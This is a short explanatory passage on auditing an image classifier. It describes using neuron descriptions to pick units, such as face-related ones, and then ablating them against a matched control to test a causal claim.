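An auditor can use descriptions to choose which units to inspect, but needs an intervention to support a causal claim. To test whether a classifier relies on faces, for example, the auditor could start with units whose descriptions contain face words and check their exemplars. The auditor would then remove those units and, on new photographs, compare the change in the classifier's predictions with the change after removing the same number of other units from the same layers.
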